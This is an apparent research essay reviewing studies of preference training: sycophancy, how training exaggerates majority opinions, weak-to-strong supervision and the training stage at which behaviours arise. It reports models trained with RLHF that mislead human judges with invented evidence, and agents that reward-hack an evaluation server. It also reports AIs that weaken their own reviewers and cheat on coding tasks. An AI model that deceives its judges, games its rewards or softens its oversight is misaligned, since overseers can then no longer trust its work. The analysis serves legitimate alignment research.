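*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) includes a test in which a user describes themselves and their opinions, then asks a question with two possible answers. Anthropic's largest models chose the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on some topics. The rate was about the same whether the models had many steps of RLHF or none. The researchers suggested that the models had learned this from online discussions between like-minded people.

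OpenAI's models gave very different results on the questions about language research. An answer chosen at random would match the user's view 50% of the time.

| OpenAI model | Training after pretraining | Matched the user's view |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | None | 49% |
| code-davinci-002 | None | 57% |
| GPT-4 base | None | 57% |
| davinci-instruct-beta | Imitation of examples | 53% |
| text-davinci-002 | Imitation, including of highly rated model outputs | 95% |
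| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning with PPO | 93% |

Here OpenAI's base models are barely sycophantic, but two of its later models are extremely so. Prompt wording doesn't explain the difference from Anthropic's results, because using Anthropic's wording changed the OpenAI figures by only a few points. The two companies' pretraining data may differ in ways that matter, but neither has published enough detail to check.

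The OpenAI figures also don't show an effect specific to reinforcement learning. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from code-davinci-002 without it, by training the model to imitate human demonstrations and the model outputs that labellers had rated highest. Agreement still rose from 57% to 95%, and the demonstrations could have caused some or all of that rise.

Both companies' results are compatible with the theorem. With a reward difference of 0.5 and β = 0.25, a model that starts at 50% agreement ends at 88%, while one that starts at 90% ends at 99%. The same comparisons would therefore look like the main cause of sycophancy in the first model and a minor cause in the second. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and inferred that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. They add that training with a reward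 model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have removed it, which did not happen.

These models are old, and the two-answer test covers opinions, where agreeing with the user is not necessarily an error. The test measures how much a user's stated view influences the model's answer, which is only part of sycophancy.

### What one reward function does to divided judges

Agreement with the user is one way a model can take sides. It can also take the side of whichever judges were more numerous. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write the relevant equation for judges whose preferences vary. If judges of type s have their own reward function r_s, the choices in the dataset follow the average

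P(A preferred to B) = average over s of sigmoid(r_s(A) − r_s(B))

The developer then fits a single reward function to that average. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that tiredness or distress shared by a whole workforce of judges would push their choices in the same direction, so collecting more choices would not remove the bias. They have no data yet. The equation applies equally to groups of judges with different tastes.

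Suppose 70% of judges always prefer story A, which has a happy ending, and 30% always prefer story B, which has a sad one. A reward difference of log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 fits this split exactly. If the starting model writes the two equally often, the ratio of happy to sad endings after training is (0.7/0.3)^(1/β).

| β | Happy endings | Sad endings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
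| 0.25 | 97% | 3% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

The policy reproduces the split among the judges when β = 1. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the minority's preference nearly disappears, even though the reward model predicted all the judges' choices as well as any single function could.

The option most judges prefer doesn't always win. If 70% of judges slightly prefer A and choose it 55% of the time, while the other 30% choose B 95% of the time, A wins only 40% of the comparisons. A single reward function favours the option with more votes in total, so a minority with consistent tastes can outweigh a majority that hardly cares.

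### Opinion data mixed from 0% to 100%

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether training exaggerates a majority in practice. They took multiple-choice questions from surveys of Americans and kept those where two groups differed in their most common answer. There were 200 such questions for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. For each division, they built eleven training sets, with one group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

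The team trained three base models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning. One used nothing else, and the other four added DPO, reinforcement learning, or both in either order. For reinforcement learning, the team used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against the model's other answers to the same question.

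The team counted how often the model's answer matched each group's most common answer. If one group gave 70% of the training answers, and the model matched that group on more than 70% of the questions where it matched one group or the other, training had exaggerated the majority's share.

All five paths exaggerated in this way on questions whose meaning the training data covered, even when the test used different wording. Supervised fine-tuning alone was enough to cause it, so the exaggeration doesn't come only from comparisons or reward functions. The paths that ended with DPO exaggerated about as strongly as supervised fine-tuning alone, and those that ended with GRPO exaggerated least. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO has little to learn from once nearly all the model's sampled answers are the same, because it relies on differences between their rewards.

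The exaggeration remained when the team used the models' full probabilities. They checked this because recording only a model's most likely answer would turn a 70% leaning into a 100% score, which could have explained the exaggeration. The effect became much weaker when the models reasoned before answering.

The models also moved towards the more common group on questions the training data did not cover, so a model trained mostly on one party's answers gave answers somewhat closer to that party's on new topics. This shift was smaller than the one on the trained questions. It levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers, while answers to the trained questions kept becoming more one-sided.

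The team then tried to undo a learned leaning in a Llama model. A second round of supervised fine-tuning, on data split roughly evenly between the parties, brought the model back to the middle wherever it started. DPO on evenly split data left the leaning almost unchanged. This is because, in the exact solution, if each side wins half the comparisons, the reward difference is zero and every weight is the same, so the best policy is the starting model. Restoring balance with DPO required a clear majority of comparisons favouring the other side, and a stronger original leaning required a larger majority.

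These are survey answers a few words long, and the team assigned the winners from each group's most common answer, without a judge comparing two pieces of writing. The results show how training handles divided opinions, but the effect might be different for divided tastes in stories, because a story can please both groups in a way that a single survey answer can't.

A developer could instead tell the model who the user is and let it learn each group's preferences. That would suit matters of taste, such as whether a story should have a happy or sad ending. On questions of fact or judgement, it risks the sycophancy that Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed when they added user profiles.

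### A preference for familiar text

Disagreement among judges is one reason training can narrow what a model writes. Another is that judges may favour text that feels familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested this on one of NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, in which people had rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. When two answers to the same prompt were rated equally correct, people tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the one that a base model assigned a higher probability. Psychologists have long known that people like things more when they are familiar or easy to process.

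Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting reward as the answer's true quality plus a bonus for familiarity:

r(y) = q(y) + α log π₀(y)

Putting this into the exact solution gives

π(y) proportional to π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y)/β)

If several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and only the first term matters. Training would leave their relative frequencies unchanged without the bonus, but the bonus raises each starting probability to a power greater than 1, which makes common answers more common. Suppose a model opens stories in three equally good ways, 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, and α equals β. The power is then 2, and the shares become 78%, 20% and 2%. Halving β makes the power 3 and raises the first share to 89%. This could explain the loss of variety that Kirk and colleagues measured in summaries after RLHF.

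The familiarity effect may partly reflect quality. A base model gives a low probability to clumsy sentences as well as to original ones, and two equally correct answers can differ in clarity. If judges prefer the more probable answer because it reads better, it is right to reward it. The HelpSteer judges also gave ratings rather than comparisons, and they rated an assistant's answers, where originality matters less than in a story.

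The variety does not seem to be lost for good. Zhang and colleagues asked trained models to write several answers to a prompt and state how likely each one was. In creative writing, this made the outputs between 1.6 and 2.1 times as varied as when the models were asked for a single answer. The models could still write less familiar stories, although they rarely did when asked for only one.

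## Does it work when people cannot judge the answers well?

Length and flattery can sway people even when they are able to tell which of two answers is better. On some tasks, such as checking a very long program, even careful people can't tell which answer is better. Preference training helps with these tasks only if a model trained on tasks people can judge well also behaves well on tasks they can't.

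In the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) described an extreme version of this hope, in which the developer trains a model on ordinary human preferences and hopes it has learned human values well enough to apply them everywhere. Leike said he had been sceptical, but that researchers should run the experiment.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that training on human judgements might work even when people cannot judge the answers well, because the judgements would only have to bring out knowledge the model already has. For example, a model that can write complicated code probably also has some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. But training may bring out something else. A commenter on Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) expected the most likely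 failure to be a system that looks good to its human supervisors without being good.

Comparisons on easy tasks don't determine whether a model learns to be right or to convince the judge, because both earn the same reward on those tasks. The rewards differ once the developer adds tasks that people judge badly. If judges approve 60% of the correct answers to these tasks and 70% of the wrong answers with polished arguments, training favours the polished wrong answers. Leike's hope is about training on well-judged tasks and then using the model on harder ones, so experiments that train on badly judged tasks don't test it.

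### Training on tasks that people judge badly

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when judges often make mistakes. The tasks had known answers, so the researchers could measure both whether an output was right and whether people believed it.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could consult the passage but had only three minutes to decide. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, the model wrote programs for coding problems with an average of 34 tests each. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

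The team trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO against three rewards. Two were reward models for reading, one trained on people's ratings of single answers and the other on about 39,000 comparisons collected on Chatbot Arena. The third, for programming, used no human judgements. It rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the few simple tests that judges tended to write.

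| Task | Source of the reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Ratings of single answers | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading | Comparisons | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved more of the outputs after training, but correctness barely improved in any of the runs. The judges of the reading task were weak from the start, and after the model was trained on the ratings, their error rate was above the 50% expected from random guessing.

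In the run with ratings, about a third of the extra errors came from rejecting correct answers, assuming the share of correct answers stayed the same. Errors rose by 15.6 points and approvals by 6.0, so approvals of wrong answers must have risen by 10.8 points, as a share of all answers, while approvals of correct ones fell by 4.8. In the other two runs, the extra errors came from accepting wrong answers.

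The judges used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they did not put in less effort. Their comments suggest they were misled because models trained on the reading task supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and contradicted themselves less. One trained model's program passed every test its judge wrote, but only 26.8% of the official ones. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its layout was clear enough for judges to find the error.

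As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers. The models were right more often, and people's approval of wrong answers rose much less. Reinforcement learning alone therefore did not mislead people as much.

### What was wrong with the reading experiment?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the original study's code cut the stories to about 480 tokens before passing them to the policy. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained the information needed to answer the questions, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as unanswerable. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, without any of the story.

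A policy has little chance of learning to be right when its reward model has not seen the story, because the reward model can only respond to how plausible an argument sounds. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. The starting accuracy was no better than guessing, which they attribute mostly to limited supervised fine-tuning, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning to use reading skills it already had.

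Another run kept the new model and the reasoning but removed the stories again. Accuracy stayed near 50% and did not fall as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking only if accuracy falls, so by their definition the problem had disappeared even though the stories were still missing. This conflicts with their claim that the missing stories were entirely responsible for the original reward hacking. Wen and colleagues had predicted only that the reward would rise without a matching improvement in correctness, which still seems to describe this run.

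The re-examination covers only the reading task with the reward model trained on comparisons. Nobody has repeated the run in which the judges' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, although its reward model also did not receive the story. Nobody asked people to judge the new models' answers either. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, because its code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions. The code also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that judges found hard to read.

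Wen's team replied that they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. That is a reasonable defence of hiding the story from the reward model but not from the policy, since a model doing work its judges can't check would normally have read the material itself. The corrected run has the opposite limitation, because its reward model reads the whole story, like a judge who can check the answer. Neither team tested a policy that has the full text with a judge who doesn't.

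The human results still show that RLHF can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without anyone intending it. But in the reading task the models had almost no way to earn reward by answering correctly, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

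### Can a strong model learn from a weaker judge?

Burns and colleagues, working at OpenAI in 2023, replaced the human judge with a small language model. They trained this weak supervisor on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the stronger model on correct labels to find out how well it could do. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

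gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the strong model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that merely copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 standard language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Reward modelling, where students predicted people's choices between ChatGPT answers, was among the least successful cases. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap there, and almost never more than 20%.

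One reason was that students learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy at reward modelling rose early in training and then fell, all within the first pass through the data. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the gap, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Training the student first to predict the text of the ChatGPT answers, without labels for which ones people preferred, helped more, adding 10 to 20 points. Combining this with stopping at the peak brought the total share of the gap recovered to 30% to 40%.

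Leike called these results some evidence that RLHF will not scale, but stressed that the argument is an analogy. People can usually still tell whether a chatbot's answer is good, and they don't make the same mistakes as small models.

Burns and colleagues give two reasons their results could be too optimistic. Future models will have learned from human writing how people judge things, so they may copy human errors more easily than these students copied a small model's errors. The students had also probably read human discussions of similar tasks in pretraining, which makes the right answers easier to bring out, and no such text would exist for a task beyond human ability. The study measured the accuracy of the reward models but did not train a policy against them, so it is unclear whether a policy would overoptimise them.

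A 2026 Anthropic project recovered far more of the gap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes how a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned from a weaker one with half a billion. Two researchers spent seven days improving four known methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a set of chat preferences. Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days, 800 hours in total across the agents, and recovered 97%. But according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results disappeared in production.

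The agents also had a server that evaluated their methods, and Anthropic reports unanticipated reward hacking. Such a server would have no correct labels to use on a task that nobody can judge. Anthropic considers automated research practical for problems whose outcomes can be graded, and regards a general solution to weak supervision as a way to extend it to problems whose outcomes cannot be graded.

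### From easy problems to hard ones

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested an idea closer to Leike's hope. They assumed that people can supervise easy problems reliably but cannot supervise hard ones. In competition mathematics, they treated the three lowest difficulty levels as easy and the top two as hard. They trained reward models on easy problems to judge whether each step of a solution was correct, then used those models to score solutions to hard problems.

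The reward models were useful for choosing among several attempts, more so on hard problems than on easy ones. In a similar test with code, a 34-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on introductory problems solved 6.0% of harder, interview-level problems with its most likely answer. It solved 10.7% when a reward model trained only on introductory problems chose the best of 16 attempts.

Training a policy against the reward model helped less. The table gives the results for 7-billion-parameter models, which the team first fine-tuned on easy problems from one of two datasets.

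| Fine-tuning data | Reinforcement learning | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | None | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| PRM800K | Easy problems, answers checked | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| PRM800K | All problems, with the reward model | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath | None | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| MetaMath | Easy problems, answers checked | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| MetaMath | All problems, with the reward model | 53.8% | 16.0% |

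The test had about 260 hard problems, so the full method solved seven more of them with one dataset and three more with the other. Most of this gain came from practising on easy problems with an answer key. Adding hard problems and the reward model raised the number solved by only about two in each case. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can recognise good solutions to harder problems, but it gives much weaker evidence that training against the reward model makes a policy better at solving them.

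Later work casts doubt on whether skill at easy problems extends to hard ones. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, using the past results of thousands of language models. They fine-tuned a model on one level at a time and tested it on the others. The model improved mostly on nearby levels, and training sometimes made it worse on levels far from the one it was trained on.

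Kordi and colleagues present this as a challenge to Sun's claims, but they tested only supervised fine-tuning. Sun's main claim is that models that judge solutions generalise better than models that write them, and Kordi's experiments did not test models that judge solutions. Some training sets were also tiny. One benchmark had 756 questions, or about 76 per level.

Questions that people consider hard, for example because they belong to a higher school grade, were often no harder for the models. A developer who trains a model on tasks that people can easily judge therefore can't assume that, for the model, the remaining tasks are slightly harder versions of the same thing.

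*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on the two hardest of five difficulty levels did better at every level than models trained on the three easiest. The result is useful when hard problems come with answers, but it doesn't help a developer whose judges can assess only the easy ones.

### Can AI help people judge?

A developer can also try to improve the judging. In his talk, Leike described an OpenAI project in which people planted bugs in code written by ChatGPT and the team used RLHF to train a critic to point them out. The critic missed fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT did. Leike estimated that the improvement was roughly what 30 times as much pretraining compute would bring. However, the critic was tested on the same kind of bugs it was trained on.

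The team then measured whether the critic's comments helped people tell correct programs from faulty ones without running them. Judges were right more often on average with the comments, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leike expected a stronger critic to have a larger effect.

Another OpenAI project trained a model to write solutions to school maths problems that are easier to check. One version of the model was trained to write correct solutions that a small checking model would accept, and another to write wrong solutions that it would accept. Over several rounds of training, the solutions became easier to judge, and people given 45 seconds per problem judged them faster and more accurately. When the team rewarded only correctness, people became less accurate. The trade-off for easier checking was that the model solved far fewer problems than it was capable of solving.

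Critics are most valuable when they catch the errors that people miss. Bowkis and colleagues argue that optimisation concentrates an AI's errors among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose a model makes 100 errors that are easy to spot and 100 that are hard to spot, and training removes 90 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. The model now makes half as many errors, but 90% of those left are hard to spot. A critic that misses the same errors as the reviewers would not change this.

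Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that current AIs' work on hard-to-check tasks often seems to go well and later turns out to have gone much worse. A separate AI reviewer gives a reasonable picture of how the work went in fairly simple cases. But when an AI sets up its own reviewers, its instructions sometimes make their reviews less critical. These are one researcher's impressions, and they don't show whether preference training causes these problems.

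Maths and code are imperfect stand-ins for tasks with no answer key. Hard maths problems consist of many steps like those in easier problems, and a valid step is valid at any level, so a reward model can apply what it learned about steps in easy problems to hard ones. It is much less clear that judging a paragraph takes the same skills as judging a novel. Critiques of code are also easier to check. A judge can look at line 40 to check a claim that it fails when a list is empty, but has no comparable way to check a claim that a story's ending is unearned. In that case, the judge may simply adopt the critic's opinion.

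To measure progress without an answer key, Leike proposes deliberately adding flaws to an answer. Even if nobody knows how good a long summary is, a version with a false claim added is almost certainly worse, so a good judge should prefer the original. He warns that it is hard to make such flaws natural. A judge could learn to spot planted errors and still miss the ones a model makes after training has removed those that people noticed.

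## At which stage of training is the behaviour acquired?

In 2022, a writer using the name janus described a puzzling habit in one of OpenAI's models. When asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When asked whether bugs are real, it almost always replied that there was no one answer to the question, and it often gave the next word of this reply a probability above 99%. An older base model, davinci, answered both questions with much more variety. The post, now called *Mysteries of mode collapse*, originally had "due to RLHF" at the end of its title. (Mode collapse means that a model concentrates on a few of its possible outputs.)

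OpenAI trained this model to imitate human demonstrations and highly rated outputs, without reinforcement learning. RLHF had seemed a good explanation for the behaviour because maximising reward tends to reduce variety. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus recalls discussing the behaviour with dozens of people over several months without anyone correcting the mistaken belief that the model was trained with RLHF.

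The correction doesn't entirely rule out RLHF as a cause. A commenter on the update quotes Leike, who worked at OpenAI, as saying that the rated outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned their behaviour from those outputs. Leike did not say how OpenAI had trained them.

A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, compares text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The newer model did not favour 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model's answers were not consistently more varied than the two trained models'. One commenter objected that text-davinci-003's poems were far more alike than text-davinci-002's.

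Both observations could be right, because a model can vary its words and still reach the same ending. Christiano told janus about an OpenAI model, accidentally overoptimised for positive sentiment, that ended every text with a wedding party. A test of how evenly the model spreads probability over the next word could easily miss that. The explanation for the habit therefore depended on where the training examples came from and how the tester measured variety, as well as on the training method.

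### Does later training only choose a format?

Some researchers think that post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, contributes much less. Zhou and colleagues called this view the superficial alignment hypothesis in their 2023 LIMA paper. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training", and that post-training teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people. Their main evidence was that a base model became strong at following instructions after training on about 1,000 example answers.

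In the same year, Lin and colleagues obtained similar behaviour without further training. A base model followed instructions when they gave it a carefully designed prompt that explained the task and included a few examples.

Neither result shows that examples or prompts can replace comparisons, because a model can follow instructions without writing the answer people like best. Even when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time.

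Critics of the hypothesis, including Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024 and later Lambert, point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving as developers add training data. They argue that if the ability were already there, a few examples should bring out all of it. A defender can reply that some abilities are harder to bring out than others. Both sides can accept the same results and still disagree, because the hypothesis does not define "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely.

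### Measuring the information a model still needs

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace those words with a quantity. They ask how long a computer program has to be to reach a given score on a task when it can use a pretrained model:

complexity of task T at score δ, given model θ = length of the shortest program that uses θ and scores at least δ on T

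Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise require a very long program require only a short one if the program can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest possible length exactly, so the team looked for short programs that worked. The length of each one is an upper limit on the shortest possible length.

Some of the programs add a prompt to the model's input, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and the rest contain a compact set of changes to the model's weights. A program's length includes its prompt, examples or weight changes, but not standard software libraries.

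The team used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, which is one bit at 50% and nearly seven at 1%. Examples close to what the model would have written anyway therefore take few bits to store.

The programs were often tiny. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A 545-byte program raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a 499-byte program raised the 7-billion-parameter version from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference. The best scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, required much larger programs, slightly longer than 1.25 megabytes.

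Under this definition, the critics' objection is that whether later training counts as superficial depends on the score a developer wants. A 151-kilobyte program brought the larger Olmo model to 78.4% on GSM8K, but much longer programs hardly improved on that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues infer that reaching the model's full performance may require considerably more information.

The approach is harder to apply to stories or summaries, because the definition requires a function that scores every answer. The team used tasks with automatic scores. A researcher could score stories with a reward model instead, but would then be measuring how much information it takes to get a high score from that reward model.

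### Why a short program can change a lot

A program's length measures how much information a developer must add, which can be very different from how much behaviour changes. A prompt telling a model to refuse every request takes a few bytes but would change nearly everything the model does.

The program's length also doesn't measure the work of finding it. Suppose a developer writes a million prompts, pays people to compare the resulting answers, and keeps the best prompt. Anyone who has the list can identify the winner with 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is about a million. But finding those 20 bits took a huge number of human judgements. Comparisons can therefore play a large role even when the final change is small.

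Small changes can also have large effects in experiments on models' internals. In *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept a model's weights fixed and trained between 256 and 16,384 extra numbers that adjust its internal activations as it writes. This gave results competitive with DPO on three tasks, including Reddit summaries. But the starting models had already been through SFT or instruction training, and the team did not match the data or computation used for the two methods.

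In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the weight changes made by DPO into a compact part, with the strongest directions of change, and a remainder. On problems with checkable answers, the compact part alone reproduced most of the visible change in behaviour, and the remainder alone did very little. But when they restricted training to the compact part, the model did not learn everything that full training had taught it, especially for unfamiliar problems.

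### Following opinions through training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured what models said about contested subjects as training progressed. They took four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and applied SFT using either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers generated by text-davinci-003. They then applied preference training.

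At regular intervals, each model answered 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral towards or opposing the topic, and the team averaged the probabilities it gave each option. An increase of 0.10 in support means the average probability of a supporting answer rose by 10 percentage points. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

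Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of the smallest Llama model's answers by 0.38, and nearly all of that change came in the first tenth of training. Training on Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged and raised the supportive share by 0.15. The models had picked up the leanings of their training data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat conversations were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive.

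The preference stage usually changed stances less. The table shows how much support rose after training on the UltraFeedback comparisons. SimPO is a variant of DPO that does not measure change from the starting model.

| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Action on climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |
| DPO | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| SimPO | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal, which seems too strong. A rise of 0.27 is smaller than WildChat's effect on neutrality but larger than Alpaca's effect on support, although these figures concern different topics. DPO had a small effect on support, but it reduced the probability of neutral answers by 0.10 to 0.13 on all three topics, and on immigration and climate most of that probability shifted to opposing answers.

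The changes weren't larger because the chosen and rejected answers in UltraFeedback usually took much the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. If both answers support immigration, choosing one over the other doesn't show whether supporting it is better than opposing it.

To test this explanation, the team had a language model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They labelled the supporting answers as better in one version of the data and the opposing answers as better in another. The next table shows the effect on answers about immigration for the smallest Llama model after SFT on WildChat.

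| Method | Change in support when supporting answers won | Change in opposition when opposing answers won |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 | +0.08 |
| DPO | +0.53 | +0.46 |
| SimPO | +0.15 | +0.02 |

DPO now changed stances more than SFT had. On abortion, its effects were even larger, at 0.84 and 0.90. The two versions of the data contained the same text and differed only in which way round the labels went, which a single bit can record, yet training on them moved the model strongly in opposite directions.

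The differences between methods are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its KL penalty, and they found larger changes with a weaker penalty. But their learning rate, which governs the size of each training step, was 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. Some of DPO's apparent strength may come from the higher rate.

PPO sometimes had a strong effect too. In the runs that began with Alpaca, it raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 when the preferred answers opposed it, compared with 0.26 for DPO. But the paper prints identical changes for its Llama and Qwen models in those runs, so at least one set must be wrong, and the figures need checking.

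The new models learned their initial stances during SFT, but human comparisons may have helped shape those stances in the models they copied, the same difficulty as with text-davinci-002. OpenAI had used RLHF to train text-davinci-003, which wrote the Alpaca answers. In a sample of neutral WildChat conversations, 62% were refusals, which the team traces to GPT-3.5.

### What changes at each stage in other models?

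Bhatia and colleagues tracked opinions, but other behaviour can change at a different stage. In Tülu 3, for example, most of the gain in open-ended chat after SFT came during DPO. Comparisons that contain little information about immigration may still contain a lot about which answer is clearer.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues used published checkpoints, versions of a model saved during training, to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, they compared the best scores they could reach from random weights with the best they could reach from the pretrained weights, using programs of any length they tried.

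| Starting point | School maths (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.1% | 26.6% |
| Pretrained weights | 67.6% | 68.5% |

Pretraining made most of this performance possible, but reaching these scores still took a program of about 625 kilobytes for maths and 3.1 megabytes for instructions. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes changed the scores little. Post-training had therefore supplied most of the information that the program would otherwise have needed to add.

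Post-training also raised the best scores the team could reach. For SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the best maths score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and the best instruction-following score from 49.6% to 70.5%. The post-training data of both models included training examples for these two tests, which could explain part of the improvement. The comparison also treats SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning with a verifier as one step, so it cannot show how much preference training contributed.

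Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared what models represent internally with what they answer. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by people or by AI, and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to make the same judgement. The probes distinguished the texts well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made the answers worse on average.

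When Laubrock asked instead whether statements containing a negation were true, post-training improved the answers. The probes already separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every base model, but several base models did not use that information in their answers. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the authorship answers changed during SFT.

These results support the idea that pretraining supplies much of the knowledge, but they also show that much depends on the later training that connects this knowledge to answers. In one experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to the fine-tuning data. The model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its answers on chat messages became systematically wrong.

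Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026) tests this more directly for safety-related behaviour in Gemini. The team applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the results with the production models, which had also been through the later stages. The two sets of models behaved very similarly on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and harmless requests that looked harmful. They also cheated at similar rates on a coding task that rewarded fast programs.

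This is stronger evidence than scores from successive checkpoints, because the team ran the training without the later stages. It shows that pretraining and SFT were enough to produce the behaviour. The later stages might still have an effect on a different starting model, and the team warns against applying the result to other model families or future versions of Gemini.

Knowing the stage also does not identify the data responsible. Engels and Nanda examined three traits of the SFT-only Gemini model, including confusion about the date and expressions of negative emotion, and report that removing bad examples from SFT data is often surprisingly ineffective. Their blackmail result suggests that a teacher model may pass on a trait through answers that look harmless.

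### Reward-seeking and training for capabilities

Reinforcement learning appears to matter more for reward-seeking, which means acting on reasoning about what will score highly. Reward-seeking is hard to detect in ordinary use because a model that pursues the reward gives the same answers as a model that tries to help users, as long as the grader rewards what users want.

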